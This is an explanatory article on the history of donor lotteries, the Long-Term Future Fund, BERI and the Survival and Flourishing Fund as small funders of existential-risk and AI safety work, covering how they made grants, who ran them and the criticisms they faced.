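# Smaller longtermist grantmakers: donor lotteries, the Long-Term Future Fund, BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

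## The funding gap these vehicles filled

Donor lotteries, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are four ways of funding people who try to reduce the risk of human extinction, especially from artificial intelligence. They developed between about 2016 and 2019, and all are small compared with Open Philanthropy, the foundation-like organisation that became the largest funder in the area. They differ in who provides the money and who chooses the recipients.

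### The ideas and the field around 2016

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Some give to malaria charities, others to campaigns against factory farming. Many of them hold a view called longtermism, that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that if humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive now, so even a small change in the odds of survival matters a great deal. Critics doubt that anyone can foresee such effects, or that people who may never exist have claims on the living. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential, for example through a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

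AI safety, meaning research on how to keep very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe, was a tiny field when the first of the four vehicles appeared. In 2014 two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, did almost all of the work and spent $1.75 million between them, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The paper puts spending at about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. At the end of 2016 MIRI, the largest research group, had seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents, most of whom had only just arrived. The paper also lists more than fifty organisations with some AI safety programme, but much of that total came from small academic projects that the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had begun to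 fund. All of these figures are rough, and those for industry rest on a guess of $300,000 per researcher.

Estimates of headcount are even rougher. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the number of AI safety researchers at about 30 in 2017 and 100 in 2022, according to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists 620 full-time-equivalent technical staff at 68 active organisations. The two counts used different methods, so they are only roughly comparable. If Todd was roughly right about 2017, paying one newcomer's living costs for a year would have enlarged the field by about three per cent, and very few employers could have hired that newcomer as a regular employee.

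### Open Philanthropy and the cost of a small grant

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). For most of its history, its employees worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, when it was taking on more donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz. By then it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion. It first supported AI safety in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and made the subject a focus area in 2016, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

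Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but lacked staff time. Its head, Holden Karnofsky (2015), in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, called time the resource he had to budget most carefully. He reasoned that making fewer, larger grants let a funder give away more money with the same amount of checking per grant, or check each grant more closely on the same budget. He made an exception for "seed" grants to teams with little track record, but he set their usual size at $100,000 to $250,000, enough for a small team to work full-time for a year or two and build a case for more. Even these grants were five to twelve times the size of a $20,000 grant to one person. Later that year, in *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be Recommending More/Larger Grants?*, Karnofsky (2015) explained that he had put building up staff ahead of giving away more money.

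The procedure for a single grant shows where the time went. Helen Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, described it from the inside, as the person who managed it:

1. A grant investigator, usually the programme officer for the field, gathers the basics: why Open Philanthropy should make this grant, how much the applicant needs, who else might pay, what could go wrong.
2. The investigator takes this to colleagues and asks for permission to express "strong interest". The point of the early check is to spare applicants from working up a proposal that nobody means to fund.
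3. Investigator and applicant settle the details and deal with objections from senior staff.
4. Senior programme staff or the leadership sign off, and the investigator recommends the grant.

Open Philanthropy also wrote up the case for a grant itself, where many foundations make the applicant do it.

Little of this work shrinks in proportion to the size of the grant. If every grant took an illustrative 20 hours to assess, a $2 million grant would move $100,000 per hour of work and a $20,000 grant would move $1,000. This overstates the difference, because Toner reports that larger grants got more investigation and that senior staff trusted an experienced investigator with less supervision. But even if the large grant took 100 hours, it would still move twenty times as much money per hour. A $20,000 grant probably takes nearly as much work to start assessing as a $2 million one, and far more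 work per dollar by the end.

Unknown individuals are harder to evaluate than established organisations. An organisation has past work, accounts and other funders an investigator can call, while a graduate who wants six months to read and write about AI has perhaps a blog and two referees. Someone who already knows the applicant can quickly settle questions that would take a stranger more than a week. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out its first grant, to BERI, in 2017. Its *March 2017* (2017) report listed as one reason that the fund's manager knew BERI's founder and believed in him.

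Open Philanthropy found a partial remedy. By March 2017 it had what Toner calls the 50/40/10 rule. Senior staff had to understand and agree with at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking; up to another 40 per cent could be grants they could easily imagine agreeing with; and up to 10 per cent could be "discretionary" grants, which went through some basic checks and a much shorter approval process. The rule sped up approval but did not reduce the work of finding and judging small applicants, so the gap in small grants persisted. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, a defence of the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to run to the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars. By the figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million in the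 year to March 2023, or about $35,000 each. In the same piece, a former chair counts the fund among the first to make small grants to individuals.

### Was vetting really the bottleneck?

In 2019 an anonymous founder argued in *EA is vetting-constrained* that effective altruism had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people, but that new projects went unfunded because nobody had time to evaluate them. The evidence was anecdotal. One start-up had approached at least four grantmakers, and three deferred to the fourth. That grantmaker promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and admitted at one point that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. The founder also took seriously the possibility that grantmakers had looked at new projects and found most of them not good enough.

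The grantmakers who replied disagreed with each other. Denise Melchin, who helped run a sister fund for movement-building projects, had just held her first open application round and had time to spare, but she lacked projects to fund. She had funded perhaps a quarter of the applicants and thought about half were clearly below the bar. A year later she was still getting only about twelve applications per round. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought the complaint "somewhat directionally correct". She wrote that the easy grants had already been made and that each further one took more work, because the case was confusing, the team needed advice, or the idea needed sharpening before anyone could judge it. She suspected that lowering the bar would do harm, though she could not easily say why.

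Another commenter thought the shortage was in the time of the few senior people with the expertise to judge an unusual AI project, so hiring more junior grantmakers would help less than one might think. Someone else doubted this, because venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in a field and still back start-ups on the strength of the founders.

So the founder's diagnosis was too simple, at least outside AI. Melchin's experience is evidence against a general abundance of good unfunded projects, while Zabel's is compatible with there being many projects that could have become fundable if someone had given them attention. On either account, giving the same grantmakers more money would not have done much. New grantmakers with the authority to approve projects might have helped, if they had good judgment.

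### Four vehicles and the people behind them

In a donor lottery, donors pool their money, and a draw with odds proportional to each contribution selects one of them to decide where all of it goes. The Long-Term Future Fund also pools money from many donors, but appointed managers make the grants. BERI gives university research groups free services and in its early years also ran a grant programme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process (short for "simulation process") to turn several evaluators' judgments into grant amounts.

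| Vehicle | Start | Who pays | Who decides | Typical recipient | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor lotteries | By February 2017 | The entrants | One entrant, whom a weighted draw selects | Whatever the winner chooses | The Centre for Effective Altruism discussed hosting them in 2017 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | February 2017 | Many donors, small and large | One manager at first, later a committee | Individuals and small projects | New team under Asya Bergal by 2021; 263 grants in the year to March 2023 |
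| BERI | February 2017 | Chiefly Jaan Tallinn; also Open Philanthropy and others | BERI's own staff | University research groups | Under Sawyer Bernath since 2020 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 | Chiefly Jaan Tallinn | Evaluators, known as recommenders, together with the funder | Organisations working on existential risk | Tallinn's gifts through Survival and Flourishing also reached other pooled funds in 2021 |

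A few people recur throughout this history. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and founding engineer of Skype, is its largest private donor after Moskovitz and Tuna. By July 2022 he had given BERI alone more than $7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at Berkeley, founded BERI and was later involved in the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Oliver Habryka led the revival of the discussion site LessWrong and became the Long-Term Future Fund's most outspoken manager. The fund's first manager was Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy who had previously advised a large private donor and run a shared giving account, the EA Giving Group.

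The lotteries and the Long-Term Future Fund both addressed donors' complaint that choosing well takes more time than most people have. In *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017), the Centre for Effective Altruism, which started the fund, named two existing ways to save that time. Donors could defer to a trusted expert, as members of Beckstead's group did, or enter a lottery like the one the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano had set up, in which one randomly chosen donor does the research for everyone.

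### How money reaches a recipient

*General support* is money that a recipient may spend on any of its charitable work, not only on a named project. A *fiscal sponsor* is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project that is not itself a charity, pays the project's bills and files its paperwork. Three researchers with no legal entity can accept a grant through a sponsor.

A *donor-advised fund* is an account inside a charity. The donor gives the money away permanently, gets any tax relief immediately, and keeps only the right to recommend where it goes next. From mid-2015, most of Open Philanthropy's grants came from such a fund, so Open Philanthropy legally recommended the grants and a host charity, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, made them. The Long-Term Future Fund works in a similar way. Kerry Vaughan, who set out the plan for the Centre for Effective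 Altruism in 2017, explained that donations became the Centre's property and that its trustees had to approve any grant the fund manager recommended. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) still presented the managers' choices as recommendations, pending the Centre's checks.

Grants to individuals depend on this arrangement. A donor who writes a cheque to a promising student has made a private gift and gets no tax relief for it. American law also penalises donor-advised funds that pay individuals directly. A charity that wants to support an individual has to make sure the money serves a charitable purpose, put the terms in writing and keep records, which takes almost as much work for a $5,000 grant as for a $500,000 one. A pooled fund inside a charity can set up the process once and use it for hundreds of people.

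### The same hands at first

The Centre for Effective Altruism launched four funds in February 2017, and every manager worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Beckstead ran two of the four and was also a trustee of the Centre. The Centre defended its choice of managers by arguing that they had the best judgment available and knew what Open Philanthropy was about to fund, so they could see the funding gaps.

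A forum commenter called Larks was unimpressed and asked when the money would end up anywhere different. Vaughan's answer relied on what effective altruists call *funging*. If a small donor pays for something Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded, Open Philanthropy has that much more to spend on its next-best grant, so the donation does as much good as Open Philanthropy's last dollar. Vaughan considered that a good worst case. He may well be right, but in that worst case the fund would add money without adding any new judgment about how to spend it.

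The argument in favor was that the funds could make grants Open Philanthropy would not. Vaughan listed projects that were too unusual or risky for Open Philanthropy's reputation, urgent projects, and "very small" ones that did not justify review by Karnofsky and Tuna. He also conceded that giving a few people control of more money could narrow the range of worldviews behind the funding and worsen shared biases.

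Over the next few years, lottery winners, a committee of part-time managers and Tallinn's recommenders began to make their own funding decisions. One reader of the 2019 debate asked Zabel whether it was bad that other pools of money existed, perhaps with lower thresholds, which presumably sometimes funded things Open Philanthropy had deliberately passed on.

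## Donor lotteries: letting one drawn donor decide for the pool

The donor lottery was the first of the four vehicles and needs the least administration. Two weeks of research is too much for a $5,000 gift, but it seems reasonable for the one entrant who ends up directing $100,000.

### How a draw works

The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the lotteries for several years, in roughly these steps:

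1. The Centre opens a block of a fixed size, say $100,000, and donors pay in. These are real donations, which the entrants can't take back. For the 2019–20 round, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* set an opening date of 2 December and a closing date of 17 January, with another week for the Centre to confirm that the money had arrived.
2. Each entrant receives a share of the possible winning numbers in proportion to the donation. A $5,000 entry gets 5 per cent of them.
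3. At a time that everyone knows in advance, a public source of random numbers settles the result. The first lottery used a beacon at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which puts out a new random string every minute. Because the organisers had named the exact minute beforehand, they couldn't shop around for a result they liked.
4. If the entries don't fill the block, a guarantor, also known as a backstop donor, holds the remaining numbers.
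5. The winner recommends grants up to the full value of the block, and the Centre checks them and pays.

The guarantor lets entrants know the odds and the size of the pot before they pay, however many others join. If the entries to a $100,000 lottery come to only $30,000, there is a 30 per cent chance that an entrant wins and the guarantor has to add $70,000, and a 70 per cent chance that no entrant wins and the guarantor decides where the $30,000 goes. On average these cancel out, since 0.3 × $70,000 and 0.7 × $30,000 are both $21,000, but the guarantor needs enough money to cover an unlucky draw. A commenter under *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* described the role as a commitment to take all the unclaimed tickets. Carl Shulman, who devised the lottery, was the guarantor in 2019–20, using discretionary funds he held at the Centre.

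The Centre could refuse a winner's recommendation, as with any donor-advised fund, but it seems never to have done so in the early years. In a discussion of the November 2020 grants from EA Funds, the Centre's donation platform, Sam Deere, who led the platform's technical work, said he thought no lottery winner had been refused so far. He said people tended to check unusual ideas with the staff first, and the only flat refusals he remembered concerned partisan political organisations.

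### The arithmetic

A donor who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 block has a 5 per cent chance of directing the full $100,000. On average she directs 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000, the same as if she had given the money away herself. But the lottery lets her research the decision more thoroughly for the same expected time. If she would do 80 hours of research after winning and none after losing, she spends 0.05 × 80 = 4 hours on average. If she instead spent four hours choosing where to give her own $5,000, her decision would rest on four hours of research rather than 80.

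In general, let V(x) be the good a donor does with x dollars, minus the cost of the research she would do at that scale. If she stakes s dollars in a block of size B, the lottery has an expected value of (s/B) × V(B), while giving directly has a value of V(s). The lottery is better when V(B)/B is larger than V(s)/s, that is, when she does more good per dollar with the larger sum.

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who held the money for the first draw, considered more thinking about where to give by far the most important source of returns to scale between $1,000 and $100,000. A larger donor can also pay for things that have a minimum price, such as a year's salary, and can ask experts for advice without wasting their time. If the winner finds nothing better, she can still give to the charity she had in mind at the start.

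That last fallback fails if the charity is small. Shulman's example was an organisation with a budget of $50,000, which would much rather have $10,000 for certain than a 10 per cent chance of $100,000. A donor whose favourite project is that small should give directly, particularly if she knows something about it that other funders don't. The problem mostly goes away for a donor to a whole field. In AI safety, $100,000 was around 1.5 per cent of all spending in 2016, and a winner could split it between several recipients. Shulman suggested that small donors use lotteries to reach the range of $50,000 to $500,000. He expected winners of pots in the millions to miss good small opportunities, unless they wanted to do something like found a new organisation.

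Entrants don't need to like each other's choices. If ten people each put in $10,000, each entrant has a 90 per cent chance of her $10,000 going to somebody else's pick and a 10 per cent chance of directing the others' $90,000. On average, she gives up control of $9,000 and gains control of $9,000. Shulman made an exception for entrants who would fund something harmful, and would do it more effectively with a larger sum.

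### The draws from 2017 to 2025

Shulman had been blogging about charity lotteries for some time when he proposed, in *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016), to run one through a donor-advised fund so that donors wouldn't each have to set up their own. Christiano agreed to use his account, and Shulman announced the first lottery in December 2016. Each $1,000 paid in was originally to buy a 1 per cent chance of directing $99,000. This was $1,000 less than fair odds would have given, to compensate Christiano for risking his own charitable money. Eighteen people put in a total of $45,650. Christiano then cut the pot to that amount, which guaranteed that one of them would win and removed his risk, so he dropped the fee. He told the winner that a double-or-nothing bet was available for anyone who still wanted to reach $100,000.

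The eighteen entrants included professional grantmakers, and six worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner, who described Open Philanthropy's grant procedure from the inside, paid $2,500 for a 5 per cent chance of winning. Benjamin Hoffman put in $100, largely as a gesture of support, and wrote an explanation of donor lotteries for newcomers, *Claim explainer*, which connects the idea to returns to scale. On 15 January 2017 the beacon produced a number belonging to Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had paid $5,050 for an 11 per cent chance.

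Later that year, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism (2017), Shulman and Christiano asked the Centre to take over the lottery. By May 2023 Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a share of their income to charity, hosted it. The table combines the first draw with the list on Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* page. Most of the winners' names come from *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (2019) and *The 2021 EA Funds Donor Lottery is now open* (2021).

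| Draw | Blocks | Winners, where known |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $45,650 | Timothy Telleen-Lawton |
| January 2018 | $100,000 | Adam Gleave |
| January 2019 | $100,000 and $500,000 | No entrant; an anonymous donor |
| January 2020 | $100,000 and $500,000 | Echo Nolan; Elizabeth Barnes |
| January 2021 | $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000 | – |
| January 2022 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million | No entrant; Lorenzo Buonanno; an anonymous donor |
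| January 2023 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million | – |
| January 2024 | $100,000 | – |
| January 2025 | $200,000 | – |

The blocks from 2018 onwards add up to $7.42 million, but donors paid in less because guarantors covered the unsold numbers. When no entrant won the $100,000 block in 2019, the Centre kept the entrants' money as a first reserve for backing future lotteries. Each of the two $2 million blocks was four times the top of the range Shulman had recommended to small donors. After 2023 the lottery shrank back to a single block a year, and as of April 2025 the latest draw on Giving What We Can's list was from January 2025.

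### What the winners did with the money

Telleen-Lawton took more than three years to spend $45,650. In October 2017 he taught at two workshops near Prague, and the local volunteers who hosted them impressed him. He gave their group, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, $25,000 to hire its first paid staff. He had planned to give $21,000 but raised the amount because the intermediary charged a lower fee on larger transfers. It was the largest gift the group had received, and he later estimated that without it the group would have taken at least eight more months to professionalise. The group later co-organised a summer school on AI alignment. His own $5,050 contribution would have covered about three months of the position.

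He held the other half until April 2020, when a friend told him about Epidemic Forecasting, a new project that combined epidemic models with forecasters' judgments to advise governments on Covid-19. He committed the remaining $23,500 and added some of his own money. The project was deciding how many forecasters and engineers to hire, and he thought the usual institutional funders might take much longer to commit. He thought his biggest mistake was probably not telling people he was looking for projects, since neither recipient had known about him. He also left the money badly invested, which he estimated cost at least $5,000.

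The best-known account is Gleave's *2017 donor lottery report* (2018). He explains how he made his decisions, mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations he chose still needed money. His largest known grant was $70,000 to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on feeding people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. *Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) progress* (2018) confirms the amount and says ALLFED still had considerable room for more funding. Gleave's report won third place and $250 in a monthly prize for writing on the EA Forum, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Forum Prize winners for November 2018*.

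The anonymous winner of the $500,000 block in 2019, a trader in Hong Kong, later published two reports. He had expected to give mostly to work on the far future or on building up effective altruism, but he gave up on both. He thought large donors who knew the far-future field already covered it, and he couldn't judge movement-building groups from so far away. Instead of evaluating charities from scratch, he looked for a well-known one that other donors had underrated in a single respect. He settled on the Good Food Institute, which promotes substitutes for farmed meat, because he believed that animal-welfare donors put too much faith in moral persuasion and too little in making the substitutes cheap and good. Its European affiliate got $120,000 and its Asian one $45,000.

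His second batch went to Covid-19 work. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2* lists $100,000 for Fast Grants, a rapid funder of pandemic research, and $80,000 for COVID-END, a group that tried to stop policymakers duplicating each other's evidence reviews. Another $15,000 went to small water and sanitation projects and $6,400 to a consultant who was vetting Covid charities. For Fast Grants, he spent about an hour reviewing its earlier awards and under two hours checking its reviewers. He also relied on years of reading its head, the economist Tyler Cowen. This was far less than the 80 hours of research assumed in the arithmetic, but he was probably right that vetting every grant equally rigorously would have delayed the money by months. He later wished he had given Fast Grants more. Almost two years after the draw, $133,600 was still unspent, and he decided to open a public call for proposals,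 which he thought he should have done at the start.

Of the grants described here, only ALLFED's is aimed directly at a global catastrophe, and none directly funded AI safety research. Someone who entered a lottery to increase AI safety funding would add, on average, an amount equal to their own stake, and only if they would give the winnings to AI safety.

Most of the other winners' decisions are harder to trace. In early 2022 the EA Forum's *Donor lotteries* page cited four detailed reports. Twelve blocks had been drawn by then, at least two of them without a winning entrant, so probably about half of the winners had published no detailed reasons. The organisers published grants by default, but winners and recipients could ask for privacy, and winners could stay anonymous.

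### Objections and replies

Some people are bothered when lottery winners don't explain their grants. A fund manager who makes a string of poor grants may lose donors, while a lottery winner gives once and answers to nobody beyond the charity's legal checks. The usual reply is that individual donors have never owed anyone an explanation and that demanding one would put people off. In *Should donor lottery winners write reports*, an entrant who admired Gleave's report also admitted to dreading having to produce something similar. Another forum user worried that long reports would teach winners to behave like institutions, when part of the point was that they could act on a hunch or on private knowledge of a person. These arguments are fair to donors, but voluntary reporting makes it harder to judge whether lotteries produce better grants, because the winners who write reports may well be the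 ones who took the most care.

Another complaint is that a lottery loses the judgments the other entrants would have made. Under *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season*, a commenter pointed out that one winner will probably support fewer recipients than all the entrants would have separately, even if the winner thinks harder about each one. Shulman had similarly conceded that many small donors know about local opportunities a large donor would miss, and that people who never choose a charity get no practice at it. He suggested that donors keep part of their budget to give to their own best guesses and put the rest into the lottery. That seems sensible, though it brings back some of the research time the lottery was meant to save.

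Some critics also found donor lotteries needlessly clever. One commenter on LessWrong thought the hours people spent understanding, running and deciding about the scheme were wasted, and suspected that effective altruists liked it because it was complicated. Christiano estimated that he spent three or four hours on the first lottery, which is little time for a $45,650 pool. But "I entered a lottery" is a poor way to persuade a colleague to give to charity. The word suggests gambling to anyone who hasn't heard the argument, and Giving What We Can's page puts "winner" in quotation marks.

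Donors who want someone else to choose their grants could give to a pooled fund, whose managers have more experience, receive applications and can learn from one grant to the next. A lottery winner typically starts with no applicants and no track record, and both Telleen-Lawton and the Hong Kong trader regretted being slow to ask for proposals. But a donor can enter a lottery without trusting any particular manager. A lottery also needs no permanent staff, and it can give a large sum to someone no grantmaking organisation would have thought to hire. A winner who decides that a fund's managers would choose better can still give them the whole pot.

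## How the Long-Term Future Fund chose its grants

Donors who did not want a randomly chosen entrant to decide where their money went could give to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers they knew by name in advance. They gave through EA Funds, and the managers recommended grants to applicants whose projects they thought were worth funding. As with the lotteries, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) owned the money, and it checked that each grant was legal and within the fund's purpose before paying it.

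CEA sometimes rejected grants that the managers recommended. In early 2019, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the managers recommended $20,000 for Lauren Lee, who wanted to prevent burnout among effective altruists and people working on existential risk. CEA turned the grant down because the request didn't meet the legal requirements for a grant to an individual. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA rejected that too because it considered the project outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor who knew about the application paid for the project instead.

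### One manager, 2017 to 2018

At first, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy chose all of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants himself. He made the first in March 2017, a month after the launch. Andrew Critch had asked for $50,000 to start BERI, but the fund held only $14,838. Beckstead granted all of it, and the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund provided the rest. He explained in the fund's report that he did little to check whether anyone else would have funded BERI, because he saw himself as the natural first person to ask about new ventures of this kind.

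This was a good use of a small fund, but the fund made no other grant for sixteen months, while donations kept arriving. In 2018 Henry Stanley, who had been tracking the balances on the EA Forum, found $348,167 unspent, or 95 per cent of the total. The money was held in cash, earned no interest, and had no payout date. Stanley noted that effective altruist organisations valued a donation in a year's time at 12 per cent less than one today. At that rate, a year's delay would cost the recipients about $42,000. An influx of cryptocurrency donations then helped to push the balance past $1 million.

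In April 2018 Beckstead told donors that he was a few months behind his own unpublished schedule and would recommend grants for all the money by 1 July. He wasn't reviewing unsolicited proposals from one- or two-person projects because he didn't have time to vet them. He worried less about wasting money on weak projects than about the harm they could do, either by representing important ideas badly or by lingering after they failed and keeping better projects from replacing them. He directed small applicants to EA Grants, another CEA programme, and expected to use the fund about once a year, mostly for organisations he already knew.

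Evan Gaensbauer, a forum user who wasn't a donor to the fund, collected the complaints that July. In *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018) he pointed out that the fund's web page warned off donors who preferred established organisations because the manager had a record of backing new ones, but Beckstead now planned to favour established ones. EA Grants, where Beckstead was sending the small projects, was closed to applications. In April CEA staff had promised a fuller update within a couple of weeks, but it hadn't appeared. Gaensbauer noted that the managers of the global health and animal welfare funds had jobs as demanding as Beckstead's and had paid out $1.5 million and about $750,000 that spring. He asked people to stop giving to Beckstead's two funds until something changed.

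Beckstead replied the same day that he had already recommended grants that would use up the money, and he agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better. But he said the main reason for the long gap was that Open Philanthropy, which had far more money, could pay for most of the grants he wanted to make. His answer implies that the fund had very little to do while he was running it.

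CEA paid out the money on 15 August. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists four recipients from the Long-Term Future Fund:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| MIRI, the AI safety research group | $488,994 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning | $174,021 |
| CEA, for a new project to expand academic research on global priorities | $162,537 |
| 80,000 Hours, the careers charity | $91,450 |

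Beckstead based the amounts roughly on each organisation's number of staff, with some extra for MIRI. He referred donors to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinions of the organisations. He thought a shortage of money limited their work much less than it used to, so he suggested they spend the grants on saving their employees' time, for example with better electronics or childcare. The recipients included the fund's own host, where he had been a trustee when the fund opened.

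The four grants totalled $917,002, and none went to a new organisation. Counting the BERI grant, new organisations had received about 1.6 per cent of the fund's spending in its first year and a half. This supports the concern of Larks, a commenter who had asked in 2017 when the money would end up somewhere different.

Beckstead stepped down that August. He said in a statement to CEA that he had raised the idea of leaving when he drafted his April update, though in the update he told donors only about his plans for future grants.

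### A committee with open applications

In October 2018 CEA replaced Beckstead with a team of five, which it introduced in *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*. The chair was Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur who had helped build the original LessWrong and EA Forum websites. The other managers were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, and Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation became another. CEA hoped that a team would put more work into each grant, publish fuller explanations, and find applicants through five people's contacts instead of one person's. It thought the biggest risk was that the managers would develop bad group dynamics or fail to agree. It left the global health fund with a single manager as "something of a control group".

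The managers rushed the first round to finish before the end-of-year giving season. More than fifty small projects applied. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) estimated that about $250,000 worth of these projects deserved funding, but the fund had only about $120,000 and the managers lacked the time to evaluate many of the promising ones. They made five grants totaling $95,500, with a little over half going to MIRI and Ought, a non-profit that tried to put AI alignment ideas into practice. They thought they could comfortably grant about $2 million a year in future, including $800,000 to smaller projects.

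By spring 2019 the fund's managers were advertising for individuals and small teams who were trying to start a project, or who needed less money than other grantmakers usually gave. Grants usually ranged from $10,000 to about $100,000, but the managers had given $4,500 to a one-day AI safety meeting in their first round, and in April 2019 they gave CFAR $150,000. Applications were open all year, and the managers decided on them every three or four months.

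The managers kept all the applications in a spreadsheet, where each of them could enter a vote and a suggested amount for any application. They then discussed the results until they reached an allocation. Any one of them could veto a grant. Usually the manager most excited about a grant wrote the public explanation, so donors usually read the case for a grant from its strongest supporter. In April 2019 Toner, Wage and Zhu wrote up eight of the 21 grants between them, and Habryka wrote up most of the others at much greater length, including his doubts. Some of his choices caused disputes that lasted months.

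In a public Q&A in December 2018, *What generally is your criteria for evaluating opportunities?*, Habryka compared choosing grants to investing in start-ups. He wanted to recommend a grant only if he thought the problem was important and expected the applicant's plan to work. The fund didn't score applications against fixed criteria. Habryka admitted this made it harder for applicants to guess their chances, but he thought a fixed rubric would reward people for looking prestigious and would teach him less about which projects succeed. He was also open to paying people for good work they had already done, since finished projects are easier to judge.

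Some donors asked what qualified the managers to judge research, since none had been chosen as a specialist in a field such as nuclear security. For organisations that kept their research private, as MIRI did, the managers relied on past work, the quality of the team and the general direction of the research. This is a reasonable way to evaluate people, but it depends heavily on who vouches for them.

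The managers also did this part-time. Habryka had spent about 12 hours on the first round and expected to settle at three or four hours a week, which he thought was more than the others would spend. One donor in the same session estimated that if five managers each spent 150 hours a year, and an hour of their time was worth $300, the fund would use $225,000 of labour a year. The donor thought this might be a quarter of the money the fund gave away. It would be about 11 per cent of the $2 million a year the managers hoped to give.

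### Funding people the managers knew

A large part of the case for small funds is that a manager who already knows an applicant can make a better decision in less time. But in a field of perhaps a hundred people, that applicant may be a friend, housemate or former colleague. If the manager withdraws, the committee loses its best-informed member, while if the manager votes, nobody can be sure that friendship didn't decide the grant.

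In a clear example from 2019, Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan, who planned to work on ways of proving what an AI system can and cannot represent. Zhu disclosed in his explanation that he and Srinivasan had co-founded a software company, where Srinivasan was chief technology officer. He added that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of the work. The disclosure was useful, but the only published argument for the grant came from the applicant's former business partner.

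Ties to organisations were less visible in the first round. When CEA announced Fallshaw's appointment, it said that he divided his time between MIRI in Berkeley and his home in Melbourne. The next month the committee gave MIRI $40,000, and the one-paragraph explanation of the grant did not mention the chair's connection.

In autumn 2019, Habryka answered a donor's question about how the managers handled such conflicts. A manager with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, added a comment beside the application in the spreadsheet. The other managers read the details and decided whether that person should withdraw from the vote. If the person's vote had changed the final decision, the managers described the conflict in the public write-up, and sometimes a colleague with less of a connection added a second assessment. Each manager also had a veto, so one manager could block a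 grant that depended on a friend's recommendation.

Up to then the committee had always agreed with the manager's own view on whether to withdraw. This may be because managers were careful about flagging their conflicts, or because colleagues found it awkward to overrule each other. A veto also does little about ties that all the managers share or that none of them thinks to mention. The donor found the explanation reassuring but thought the managers should have included it in the published report. Habryka had been reluctant to emphasize an informal procedure too much.

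CEA was drafting a written policy at the time with stricter rules on managers recommending grants to their own organisations or closely related ones. The draft didn't cover most of the other ties the managers had been flagging, and they were discussing a separate policy for those. Habryka expected any rule to need fairly fuzzy definitions, because conflicts can arise in so many ways. The draft covered the easier part of the problem, since employment is easy to check but only the people involved know how close a friendship is.

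The managers' contacts also influenced who applied. One reader noticed that nearly all the independent AI safety researchers in the two latest rounds had little or no public presence online, and wondered why the fund wasn't backing people who wrote interesting things on LessWrong. Habryka said he would be excited to fund them, but few had applied, and some of the grantees had come through Zhu's networking. Applicants without referees were also at a disadvantage. One of the writers the reader had in mind said he had no references because he knew few people in the research community.

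### Changes of chair and shorter reports

Fallshaw left in mid-2019 and Wage took over as chair, according to CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). Adam Gleave, who had won the donor lottery in January 2018, joined the following spring after a trial round.

By then Habryka was pulling back. In EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020) he apologised for giving shorter explanations than donors were used to. He wrote that the pandemic had upset his plans and that he had also decided to spend less time on the fund because he had become "less excited about the value that the fund can provide at the margin". He attributed this to "a variety of reasons" that he hoped to explain later, and put the chance that he would write longer reports for that round or the next at about 40 per cent. The long reports had depended heavily on one volunteer's enthusiasm, so they were always likely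 to shrink when it faded.

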